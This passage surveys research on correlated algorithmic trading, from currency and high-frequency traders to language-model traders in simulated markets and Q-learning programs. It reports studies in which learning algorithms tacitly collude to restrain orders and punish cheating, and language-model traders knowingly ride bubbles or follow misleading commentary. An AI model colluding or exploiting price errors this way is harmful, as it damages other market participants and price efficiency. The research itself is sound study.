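A study of crashes can show how rival algorithms fail together, but not how often they do. Suppose algorithms trade in the same direction on 200 of a year's 250 trading days, and one of those 200 days ends in a crash. An investigator who examines only that day will find correlated trading and may blame it for the crash, although the algorithms also traded in the same direction on 199 days without a crash. Several researchers have avoided this bias by following traders through months or years of data, most of it uneventful.

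### Computers that seldom traded with each other

In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2013) studied EBS, an electronic platform where banks and some hedge funds trade currencies. Their records run from late 2003, when computers had just begun trading there, to the end of 2007. By then, computers took part in nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading.

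The firms kept their programs secret, but EBS recorded whether a human or a computer had posted each price and whether a human or a computer had accepted it. Two programs that both want to buy euros at the same moment cannot trade with each other. Programs with similar rules should therefore trade with each other less often than chance would predict. Let HC be the volume of trades in which a human posted the price and a computer accepted it, and define HH, CH and CC in the same way. The test is the ratio

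R = (HC/CC) ÷ (HH/CH).

If traders meet at random, R equals 1 however many computers there are. Suppose computers post 40% of the prices and accept 40% of them. In every 100 trades, random matching would give 16 between computers, 36 between humans, 24 in which a human accepts a computer's price and 24 in which a computer accepts a human's, so R = (24/16) ÷ (36/24) = 1. If only 8 trades were between computers, and computers and humans each traded as much as before, there would be 28 between humans and 32 of each mixed kind, so R would be (32/8) ÷ (28/32), or about 4.6.

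In all three currency pairs, R was above 1 on more than 95% of days. Chaboud and colleagues think similar programs are a more likely explanation than similar strategies among the humans. Either could raise R, because fewer trades between computers also means fewer between humans. The researchers favor the first explanation because humans still did most of the trading and market participants told them that the early programs used only a few strategies.

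One of these strategies was triangular arbitrage, in which a trader changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and profits if the three exchange rates are slightly out of line. In 2003 and 2004, a profit of at least a hundredth of 1% was available about 0.5% of the time, but by 2007 this had fallen to 0.03%. The researchers estimate that similar trading by computers helped remove these opportunities, since many programs detected the same error and corrected it at once.

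They also looked for excess volatility, meaning price movements that don't reflect new information. If a price that rises in one five-second period tends to fall back in the next, part of the rise was probably noise. More algorithmic trading reduced such patterns, and greater similarity among the algorithms had no significant effect on them in any of the three currency pairs.

Correlation may have been harmless here because triangular arbitrage has a visible stopping point, unlike the unanchored strategies that worried Stein. Once the three rates agree, there is nothing left to gain. The result is also an average over four years, which could hide a few very bad minutes. In the version published in 2014, Chaboud and colleagues wrote that correlation did not appear to harm the market, "at least not on average". Their data do not identify individual firms, and their causal estimates assume that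 algorithms affected prices in the same way in both halves of the period.

### One stock moving, or several at once

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, tested whether high-frequency traders help or harm when prices move sharply. They used Nasdaq trades in 40 large American stocks during 2008 and 2009. Nasdaq had identified 26 firms as high-frequency traders. One of the researchers, Sokolov (2017), included the full study in his thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*.

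The researchers divided the two years into ten-second intervals, 45.2 million across all the stocks. They subtracted each stock's usual response to the S&P 500 and kept the largest 0.1% of the remaining price changes. The average price change in these 45,200 intervals was 0.48%, about 17 times the normal size. This method picks out many small shocks that never made the news. However, two-thirds of the shocks fell between September and November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, so they are not an even sample of ordinary days.

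On average, high-frequency traders absorbed part of a price move by trading a net 243 shares against it, buying when the price was falling and selling when it was rising. When only one stock was moving, they absorbed 1,296 shares. When two or more stocks moved in the same ten seconds, they added to the move instead, by an average of 549 shares per stock.

| Stocks moving sharply at once | Net shares high-frequency traders traded with the move, per stock |
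| --- | --- |
| 1 | −1,296 |
| 2 | −55 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 3 | +389 |
| 4 | +542 |
| 10 | +796 |
| 11 or more | +1,684 |

The size of the price change does not explain the switch. In the largest quarter of the moves, high-frequency traders absorbed 546 shares on average, compared with 116 in the smallest quarter.

This closely fits the distinction between single and joint failure. A trading firm can afford to buy when one stock falls because its other positions are sound, but when ten fall together, it is needed as a buyer for all ten and may already be losing money on each of them.

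A risk limit shows how quickly help can run out. Suppose a firm holds x dollars of each of k stocks. Each stock typically moves by a fraction s, and each pair has correlation ρ. The firm's typical gain or loss is

x · s · √(k[1 + (k − 1)ρ]).

If the firm keeps this figure below a fixed limit, it can hold 32% as much of each of ten unrelated stocks as it could hold of one stock alone. If the stocks have a correlation of 0.8, it can hold only 11% as much of each, so its total position is 1.1 times what it could have held in one.

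Sokolov reports that high-frequency traders cut back in each stock when several moved together. They reduced the trades that absorb price moves by more than those that add to them. He attributes this to risk controls. His estimate of what the firms could lose in the next ten seconds rose from $936 when one stock moved to over $5,000 when more than ten did. These are tiny sums for 26 trading firms, but they count only positions built up within ten seconds on one exchange. When one stock kept moving in the same direction, the firms typically absorbed its first four sharp moves of the day and then stopped.

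Shared news could produce the same switch. If a report lowers the value of every bank, a firm that sells bank stocks helps prices reach their new level, and one that buys them loses money. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* that high-frequency traders generally trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. Subtracting each stock's usual response to the S&P 500 removes the effect of some shared news, but not of news about a single industry.

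These firms normally trade slightly in the direction of price changes, and during joint moves they did so less than expected for moves of that size. The study found no sign that they started the sharp moves.

The results also depend on the length of the interval. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds, while slower traders helped prices recover. A firm that pushed the price down for one second and bought for the next nine would count as helpful over the full ten. Nasdaq handled only 30% to 40% of trading in the 40 stocks, so the firms might also have bought there while selling elsewhere. The Nasdaq data combine all 26 firms, so they cannot show whether some were buying what others sold.

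### A second fast firm arrives in Stockholm

In *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*, Breckenfelder (2019) used data that identified each firm. He studied the 30 stocks in Stockholm's main index from June 2009 to January 2010, when high-frequency trading was new to Sweden and nearly all trading in these stocks took place on one exchange. Because large international firms were moving in and out of individual stocks, he could compare a stock when one high-frequency firm was trading it with the same stock when two or more were, using other stocks as a control.

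Breckenfelder found that a second firm made trading more expensive across 228 short periods around these changes, contrary to what a simple view of competition predicts.

| Measure | Change when high-frequency firms competed |
| --- | --- |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | +5% |
| Price impact of a trade | +23% |
| Other traders' volume in orders that the market could not fill completely | from 32% to 36% |
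| Volatility over five-minute periods | +9% |
| Volatility from one day to the next | no significant change |

Economic theory offers a reason why competition between fast firms might widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $100.01 when news raises its value to $100.05. A firm that reacts first can buy at the old price and gain four cents at the market maker's expense. If only one firm is fast, it can usually change its price before slower traders react. Once a second fast firm arrives, each can trade on the other's outdated prices, so both widen the gap to cover the losses.

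Breckenfelder's trading data are consistent with this. He counted a trade as speculative if it was in the same direction as the price move of the previous five minutes and the move then reversed over the next five. Such trades rose from 29% to 41% of high-frequency volume when firms competed. Another essay in Sokolov's thesis also supports the theory. Fast traders send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, and heavy rain disrupts the signal. When rain removed the fastest firms' advantage, trading became cheaper and prices less volatile.

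Firms choose which stocks to enter, so they might have been attracted to stocks that were about to become volatile. To check this, Breckenfelder used a rule change on 26 October 2009, when the exchange reduced the tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can change, for some stocks but not others. In one group of affected stocks, high-frequency trading roughly doubled, from 8% to 16% of trading, but no new high-frequency firms entered. In another group, it tripled and new firms did enter.

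More high-frequency trading without new competitors lowered price impact by about 17%. Competition raised it by about 21%, so stocks that attracted rival firms ended up about as liquid as before on this measure. Competition also raised five-minute volatility by about 15% in this test.

Competing firms traded on the same side of the market in about 70% of five-minute periods. For two firms that each buy half the time and sell half the time, 70% agreement means a correlation of 0.4. If their trades were mistakes with that same correlation, the two firms would be equivalent to 2/1.4, or about 1.4, independent firms. But two firms can also agree because both have noticed something true.

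*Interactions among High-Frequency Traders* (Benos, Brugler and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency firms' trades in Britain were more alike than those of investment banks, but that the price changes accompanying their shared trading were permanent. If the firms had been pushing prices to the wrong level, the changes should have reversed. The sample covered the 20 largest stocks on the London Stock Exchange from September to December 2012, according to Billio's (2015) discussion of an early version. There was no great market crisis in those four months, so the results are weak evidence of how the firms would behave in one.

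The evidence on competition itself is also divided. Brogaard and Garriott studied Alpha, a Canadian trading platform, and found that liquidity improved as more high-frequency firms entered. Breckenfelder objects that Brogaard and Garriott had to guess which accounts belonged to such firms, and that Alpha handled only 7% to 18% of trading in its stocks. His own sample identifies firms clearly and has a complete record, but it covers only 30 stocks over eight months. Many of his comparisons are between one firm and two, so they do not show what effect a tenth or twentieth firm would have.

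If the harm comes from races to trade at outdated prices, changing the rules may work better than limiting the number of firms. Breckenfelder (2020), in *How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?*, points to a proposal by Budish, Cramton and Shim to hold auctions at fixed intervals, perhaps once a second, instead of trading continuously. Being a thousandth of a second faster would then rarely matter, and firms would have to compete on price.

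### Crowded holdings and offsetting trades

For slower funds, which hold shares for months, the main danger is crowding. Brown, Howard and Lundblad (2022), in *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk*, used a database of hedge funds' holdings to measure how crowded each stock was. In periods of market distress, stocks more exposed to crowding fell further than others. The three researchers add in a summary of the research that this exposure helps explain why some hedge funds suffer unusually large losses.

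The study covers crowded stocks in general instead of starting from a famous collapse, so it is good evidence that August 2007 was not a one-off. It does not prove that the funds' own selling caused the falls, because hedge funds may prefer stocks that would be fragile anyway, much as their favourites in October 2026 were often AI companies facing bad news.

*Can Competition Increase Profits in Factor Investing?* (DeMiguel, Martin-Utrera and Uppal, 2022) reaches a more hopeful result. A factor is a characteristic, such as a low price relative to earnings, that investors use to choose shares. Investors who follow the same factor raise each other's costs because they try to buy the same shares at once. When investors follow different factors, some may be buying the shares that others are selling, and their trades partly cancel out before they move the price.

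A short calculation, simpler than their model, shows how much this can matter. Suppose N investors each trade an amount that averages zero and has variance σ², every pair of trades has correlation ρ, and each unit of net buying raises the price by λ. An investor's average cost from price impact is then

λσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The bracketed term also divides N in the formula for the effective number of independent agents. With ten investors and a correlation of 0.9, each pays 9.1 times as much as she would trading alone. The other nine add nothing to her average cost if their trades are unrelated to hers, and they reduce it if they tend to trade in the opposite direction.

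DeMiguel and his co-authors tested the idea with 18 factors and the holdings of mutual funds. In an earlier version of the paper, *What Alleviates Crowding in Factor Investing?*, they estimated that this offsetting raises the amount of money that can usefully be invested in the strategies by 45% and profits by 22%. Martin-Utrera told Benefits Canada, in *How to beat the crowd in factor investing*, that two investors with different factor strategies can each make the other's trading cheaper.

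These findings are compatible with those of Brown and his colleagues. Offsetting trades lower costs while investors are free to follow their own strategies, but not when debts force funds that own the same shares to sell together. Even when forced to sell, funds with different holdings would sell different assets. Mutual funds also usually borrow much less than hedge funds, so their records are a poor guide to forced selling.

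More recent data suggest that the danger of crowding depends on the strategy. *Not All Factors Crowd Equally* (2025) tests a measure of crowding on returns from 2001 to 2024. It defines a crash as a return in the worst tenth, a much milder event than the collapses of 2007. Crashes were 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely when reversal strategies, which bet that past price moves will be undone, were crowded, but only 0.38 times as likely when momentum strategies were crowded.

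The first result is consistent with August 2007, when a simulated reversal strategy lost heavily. The second fits poorly with Stein's warning about momentum, but the data end before the autumn of 2026, when hedge funds lost money on crowded momentum shares, and that episode might weaken the result. Crowding also did not predict average returns, so average performance alone would have given investors little warning of the greater risk.

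### Why the mix of strategies matters

Diversity can also make a market unstable if the wrong strategies have most of the money. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with three kinds of trader. Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of an asset's value and sell when it is above. Trend followers buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value or trends.

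A stripped-down version with fixed amounts of money shows why the proportions matter. Let d be the gap between the price and the asset's true value. In each period, value investors close a fraction a of the gap, and trend followers extend the last price change by a fraction b. Ignoring further noise,

next d = d − a·d + b·(d − previous d).

Suppose noise traders push the price $10 above the asset's value, and a is 0.2. The table shows what happens as trend followers control more money.

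| Trend followers' strength, b | Highest price reached | Lowest price afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10 above value | never falls below value |
| 0.5 | $13 above | $0.88 below |
| 0.9 | $20 above | $14 below |
| 1.1 | $27 above | $38 below, and later swings are larger still |

The traders' rules stay the same in all four cases, and only the amount of money behind the trend followers changes. Once b is above 1, the swings keep growing however strong the value investors are, because the value investors' trades create new price changes for the trend followers to extend. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, also found that value investing does not necessarily keep prices close to values, and that combining it with trend following can produce booms and busts.

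In the full simulation, the proportions change as traders gain and lose money. Scholl and his co-authors find that each strategy's average return depends strongly on how much money is already in it and in the others. They adapt the community matrix from ecology, where it records how growth in one species affects every other. In their version, each entry shows how more money in one strategy would change another's returns.

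This feedback shrinks strategies with poor returns, so it would slowly bring the market to an efficient balance if luck played no part. But profits are too erratic for that to happen reliably. Suppose one strategy beats another by an average of 2 percentage points a year, but the difference in any one year typically varies by 20 points. Even over 25 years, luck typically shifts the average difference by 4 points, twice the true advantage. Investors can therefore spend decades moving money into the worse strategy, and the market can drift towards an unstable mix of strategies without anyone making an obvious mistake.

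Real markets have far more than three strategies, and traders change their rules when they lose money. A regulator applying the model would need to know how much money follows each strategy and how strongly each responds to price changes.

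## Language-model traders in simulated markets

The trading programs in the studies so far mostly followed rules that people had designed. Nobody writes a trading rule for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train the model on enormous amounts of text, and a trading firm can then show it prices and news and ask for an order. These traders are closer to the agents in the multipolar-balance argument than earlier programs are, because companies build agents for many other jobs on the same models.

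A few companies make most of these models and train them on similar text with similar methods, so traders with different owners might still make the same mistakes. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets, where they set the true value of a share and so know exactly how wrong each price is.

### Separating correction from everything else

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each order into a part that corrects the price and a remainder:

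order = λ × (value − price) + remainder.

Here λ is the average number of shares a model buys for each dollar the share is underpriced. The researchers estimate it by fitting a straight line to the model's orders. If λ is 1.5 and a share worth $120 costs $100, the correcting part of the order is 30 shares. If the model buys only 24, perhaps because the price has been falling or an analyst sounded pessimistic, the remainder is −6. If the models' remainders are correlated, they create a correlation floor.

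Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 invented trading situations, which differed in mispricing, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They asked each model five times per situation, averaged the answers and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more alike when both models scored higher on general ability, whether ability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a rating based on people's votes between models' answers. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

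A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the researchers calculate that averaging over any number of models cannot reduce the variance below 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' remainders. Averaging the seven models therefore reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent ones would, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.1.

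The link with ability is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. That p-value is what 21 independent observations would give, but the 21 pairs come from only seven models, which provide much less evidence. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model can shift six data points.

The result about providers is weaker still. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour, but they have too few pairs of models from the same company to support that. The paper lists eight models for these experiments, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any seven of them include only three such pairs.

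Erratic answers could also explain why weaker models seemed less alike. Suppose two weak models have the same tendencies, but half the variance of each remainder is random. Their measured correlation would be 0.5, while two stronger models with the same tendencies and no randomness would have a correlation of 1. Averaging five answers reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. If randomness explains the result, a large crowd of weak models would push the price as far as a crowd of strong ones, because the randomness would cancel out and leave the shared tendencies.

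Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a remainder is not necessarily a mistake. It includes everything except a straight-line response to mispricing, so it can include a sensible reaction to an analyst's opinion that all the models saw. The models would also have similar remainders if they limited very large orders in similar ways.

### Accurate estimates and misleading commentary

The same researchers then simulated markets in one share, each lasting 100 rounds. The share was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. Each market contained language-model traders of one kind (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash) and noise traders, who bought and sold at random. After each round the price moved in proportion to the traders' average net order.

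Prices stayed closer to value when language models made up more of the market. When every trader was a language model, prices missed value by an average of $1.33 with Gemini, which traded most aggressively on mispricing, $1.69 with Haiku, and $2.10 with Sonnet, the most cautious. Similar behaviour helped here, as it did when many currency programs corrected the same gap between exchange rates. But the traders received a noisy estimate of the share's value, so the result mainly shows that they buy when the price is below a number they are given and sell when it is above.

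In a second set of markets, every trader read eight comments each round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, language models still kept prices closer to value than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight comments said the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. A trader who believed this would value a share worth $120 at only $92 to $96, and would sell at $100 when she should buy.

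When only language models traded, the misleading comments made the average pricing error five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards value fell from 100% with generic comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with misleading ones.

Because the comments told the traders which estimate to use, the experiment partly tests whether they follow instructions. But that alone doesn't seem to explain the size of the error. Traders who followed the comments exactly would leave the price 20% to 23% too low, or a little over $20. If the price in the noise-trader market started at $100, the two jumps in value would make it wrong by at least $10 on average, and an error five times as large would be at least $50. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times, so the exact multiple deserves little weight.

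The simulation also left out anyone who could have profited from the mistake. The noise traders ignored all information, and the market maker set its quotes around the current price. Amaranth had rivals who disagreed with it, but here every informed trader read the same comments. The experiment therefore shows how badly a market can go wrong when nobody has an independent view, but not how many independent traders would be enough to prevent this.

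The claim in the paper's title combines two results that the researchers measured separately. Their comparison of seven models suggests that more capable models behave more alike, and their simulated markets show that traders who make the same mistakes do harm. But each market contained only one kind of language model, so the similarity between different models never affected prices. The researchers also did not systematically compare weak and strong models in the markets. They varied the share of traders that were language models, but left the effect of adding more traders for later work.

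### Ignoring the crowd without being independent

Traders can also move together because they copy one another. Economists call this herding when a trader sets aside her own information to follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, and compared the professionals' decisions with those of four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

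Participants trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each sees what earlier participants did and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A computer adjusts the price after every trade. In the first version of the experiment, the price fully reflects the earlier trades, so the best policy is always to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. The models did this in 61% of decisions, and the professionals in 46%.

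In the second version, the computer sets prices as if there were only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed, so the price moves slowly and following the crowd is sometimes the better choice. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI trading advice might therefore lead to fewer bubbles.

A revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026), shows that the models overlooked useful information. In this version they never followed the crowd, although doing so would have been profitable in 37% of decisions. In one case the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Nearly all the earlier traders had private signals, so each purchase multiplied the odds that the asset was worth 100 by about 2.3, and each sale divided them by the same amount. With three more purchases than sales, the odds were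 about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal lowered them only to about 5 to 1, so the asset was still worth about 83 on average, more than its price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades, calculated that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, and chose to sell.

In the first version, ignoring earlier trades caused a different error. A model that does this never values the asset above 70, so it sells once the price passes 70, even on a good signal. The models traded against the crowd regardless of their signal in about 9% of decisions. Several models making this error would all sell at the same moment without copying other traders.

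The experiment gives each trader a separate signal, so traders who follow their signals often disagree. In the market of Ross and colleagues, everyone read the same commentary, and traders who relied on their own information made the same trade. A low rate of herding among traders is therefore weak evidence that their trades are independent. The encouraging result about bubbles holds only if the traders have different information.

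Instructions changed the result sharply. When Hansen and Lee told the models under what conditions following the crowd would be profitable, the models chose the same trade regardless of their signal in 59% of decisions. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15 in the experiment's currency. This again tests how well the models follow instructions more than how well they judge, since the researchers supplied the answer. But a trading firm would have good reason to give its models the same instructions, even if many firms following the crowd made prices less stable.

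The models also shared a colour bias. They followed their signals almost perfectly when green meant good news and red meant bad. When the researchers swapped the colours, the models followed the signals in only 51% of decisions and did the opposite in 25%, buying on bad news and selling on good. They probably learned the usual meanings of red and green from human writing, which every company uses to train its models.

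Telling language-model traders to follow others does not always work. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, simulated 32 investors who could switch every ten trading days between studying company accounts and studying price patterns. They told half of the investors to favour whichever style was more popular. This instruction had a significant effect on only one of the four models tested, though with 16 investors in each half, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. An instruction to avoid admitting losses affected all four models.

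Whether language models outperform people also depends on the task. Hansen and Lee's models made fewer errors than the professionals, but *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that language models did worse than people in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices. The models' prices settled less reliably at the level that balances supply and demand.

### Mixing different models

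Using several models instead of one should help if the models make different errors. How much it helps depends on what makes them similar. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues split the remainder again, into a part shared by one family of models, a part shared by all traders and a part specific to each trader.

Suppose these parts account for 40%, 20% and 40% of the variance. Two traders from the same family then have a correlation of 0.6, and two from different families 0.2. A hundred traders from one family are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, while a hundred traders each from a different family are equivalent to about 4.8. If everyone reads the same misleading news and the variance common to all traders grows tenfold, the correlation between families rises to 0.71. The hundred traders from different families are then equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, so variety among models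 helps much less when they all depend on the same bad information.

Traders can also be similar even when their forecasts differ. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, model a trader as first turning market data into a set of features, then weighing those features to make a forecast. For example, two traders who both track price trends and company news will often disagree if one gives more weight to trends and the other to news. But if neither tracks how much other funds have borrowed, both will miss the same signs of forced selling.

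Qiu and Han prove a limit on how far two forecasts can differ:

difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × difference in features,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Similar features shrink only the second term, so traders with very different weights can still disagree. Qiu and Han put forward the further claim, that similar features make markets less stable, as a hypothesis. If they are right, checking that AI traders make different forecasts on calm days will not show that they are independent. LeCun's plan to fine-tune many assistants from one shared model might produce exactly this pattern.

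In April 2026, two studies put different language models into the same market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, asked six traders to predict a share's price for 50 rounds. The share pays an average dividend of 3 per round and cash earns 5%, so the share is worth 3/0.05 = 60. Its price depends on what the traders expect:

price = (average prediction for the next round + 3)/1.05.

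If all six expect a price of 60, the price is 60, and if all six expect 500, it is 479, so high expectations are largely self-fulfilling. The researchers define a bubble as a price that stays above 300 for at least three rounds. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, five of six groups of people produced a bubble.

Markets with six copies of one model were usually predictable. Of 15 models, four always produced bubbles, ten never did, and one did in 40% of runs. Another market combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles in single-model markets. Bubbles formed in about half of its 50 runs, sometimes after 25 fairly calm rounds, so the four stable models did not reliably prevent bubbles.

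The scoring rule helps explain why. Traders earn points for predicting the price accurately, and nothing if they miss by more than 7. Suppose five traders predict 500 and the sixth predicts 60. Her prediction lowers the price from 479 to about 409, which is closer to the share's value, but she will probably earn nothing. She would earn more points by predicting what the others will do.

Saxena and colleagues saw this happen when they put one advanced model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always produces bubbles. They tested Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini in this role, and both began by predicting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini tried to predict the other traders' forecasts. It earned 536 points per round, against 388 for its rivals, and bubbles peaked in 6.1 rounds, compared with 6.6 in a market of six Qwens. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously. Bubbles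 in its market took 9.2 rounds to peak, but it earned only 320 points, against 406 for its rivals.

In this market, the trader that slowed the bubble earned less than its rivals and the one that sped it up earned more. Correcting prices is more profitable in real markets, because an investor who can wait may profit from shorting an overpriced share. But a fund that must report good results every month has incentives closer to those in the experiment. Gemini also had an unusual advantage. It sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions and which it had presumably learned in training. Only one of the mixtures produced such unpredictable results, and every market with five Qwens produced a bubble.

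*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used a more realistic market in which traders used their own cash and could not borrow or sell short. The share was worth 14, as stated in the instructions. Some markets had twenty copies of one model, and others had twelve copies each of two models. The table converts the published results for five of the 14 models into a typical pricing error, the square root of the average squared error.

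| Model | Typical error when trading alone | Typical error when mixed with another model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |

Mixing reduced the error for six models, including the three worst, and increased it for the other eight. A market that already prices a share correctly gains nothing from adding bubble-prone traders. Such findings can go out of date quickly, since the older of the two Llama models produced huge bubbles and the newer one priced the share almost perfectly.

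The traders' written reasoning suggests that many recognised the bubbles. When the price was above 14, they more often described the share as overpriced but worth buying to resell later. This is a problem for any argument that relies on clever agents to correct each other's errors, because an agent that notices an error may decide to profit from its growth.

Ouyang and Sui made bubbles larger or smaller by changing every trader's instructions. The price was about 17 with ordinary instructions, 22 when traders were encouraged to buy an overpriced share and resell it, and 15.4 when they were discouraged from doing so. Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators require stabilising instructions in commercial trading systems. Such instructions work in an experiment where the share's true value is stated, but they would give all traders one more thing in common. An official instruction based on a wrong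 idea of value could mislead every trader at once, as the shared commentary did in Ross and colleagues' market.

### From simulated crashes to real money

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) estimated how many similar agents it would take to make a crash much worse. They recorded how three language models traded in many short scenarios, then simulated up to 800 agents that traded the same way, each managing 300 shares. With 400 agents that sold when prices fell, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and strict loss limits removed the extra fall, but only if software outside the language model enforced them.

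The three models reacted differently to falling prices. One never traded on a price change alone. Another usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, while the third often bought after a fall if it had just opened its position. A market with all three would probably have had fewer sellers than one with 400 agents of the second kind. The figure of 400 also depends on how many shares the simulated market can absorb, so we can't infer from it how many agents could deepen a crash in a real share.

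Language models already trade with real money. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, an American broker for small investors, had more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. Saxena and colleagues describe an earlier public contest, Alpha Arena, in which the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade in real markets with the same instructions. Such a contest can show which models made money over a few weeks, but $60,000 is far too little for studying what happens to prices when many models trade alike.

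Published tests of language-model traders are a poor substitute for real trading records. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 such studies, which used historical data, simulations or live markets. Only 47 reported how they accounted for trading costs, which can turn a profitable strategy into a losing one. Even reliable profit figures would not show whether the traders made the same trades at the same time. Researchers would need records that identify the model behind each account, much as the CME's records identified individual accounts in the Flash Crash.

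## Self-taught trading algorithms that collude or run together

Unlike language models, some trading programs start with no knowledge of markets and learn only from the results of their own trades. In simulations, such programs have learned to compete less aggressively with one another or to abandon a sound investment together.

### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an entry for every action it could take in every situation. Each entry estimates how much that action will earn. The program then repeats four steps:

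1. It observes the situation, such as the latest price.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random.
3. It records the reward.
4. It moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards the new result.

The fourth step follows the rule

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + ρ × best estimate in the next situation),

where α sets how fast the program learns and ρ how much it values future rewards. Suppose α is 0.1 and the estimate for "buy four shares" is $10. If the purchase earns $20, the new estimate is $11, ignoring the future. The random choices, called exploration, are frequent at first and gradually stop. Since each step updates only the action just taken, a program that stops choosing an action also stops learning about it.

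### A market in which restraint pays

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs in a simulated market. A new asset trades in each round, and the programs act as speculators who know its true value. Noise traders buy or sell at random, while a third group ignores news and buys more when the price falls below the asset's usual value. A market maker sets the price but cannot tell the speculators' orders from the noise traders'.

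A speculator who buys an underpriced asset pushes up the price for everyone, including herself. Suppose two speculators know that an asset usually worth $100 is worth $112 this time, and each share they buy raises the price by $1.

| Speculators' orders | Price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each buys 4 (competition) | $108 | $16 each |
| Each buys 3 (a perfect cartel) | $106 | $18 each |
| One buys 4, the other 3 | $107 | $20 and $15 |

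Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each can gain by buying more while the other holds back. Human traders would usually need an agreement to keep holding back. The programs could not communicate or see each other's orders. Their only inputs were the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, and they chose among 15 order sizes. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. Across a wide range of conditions, the programs settled on smaller orders and earned more than competing speculators would.

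### Collusion through the threat of punishment

When there is little noise, the previous price shows whether a speculator cheated. In the example, a price of $106 means both speculators held back, and $107 means one did not. The programs learned to trade gently after a modest price move and aggressively after a large one, so cheating in one round led to fierce competition in the next.

An algorithm that cheats gains $2 once, then loses $2 in each round of competition that follows as punishment. Dou and colleagues set the discount factor, ρ, at 0.95, so one round of punishment counts as a loss of $1.90, slightly too little to deter cheating. Two rounds count as $3.71, which is enough.

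The programs learn this threat by trial and error rather than from their programmers. Large orders look best at first because they earn a lot against rivals that are still choosing at random. As the programs make fewer random choices, they all place large orders and their profits fall. Through the occasional random choices that remain, they learn that small orders earn more in rounds that follow a modest price move. As more programs switch to small orders, such rounds become more common, which reinforces the habit. After a large price move, large orders still earn the most, and they serve as the punishment.

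Dou and colleagues prove that this kind of collusion is impossible if noise traders are too active, because the noise traders' orders hide any cheating. It also fails if too few investors ignore the news. The market maker then mostly tries to infer the asset's value from the orders. As a result, speculators must trade cautiously to protect their information, and prices reveal too little about what rivals did.

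Collusion also weakens as the number of speculators grows. In the example with two speculators, cheating raises a speculator's profit for that round by at most an eighth. In the same cartel with ten speculators, cheating could triple that profit. On this point the multipolar-balance argument holds, because more rivals make the market more competitive.

### Collusion through a shared learning error

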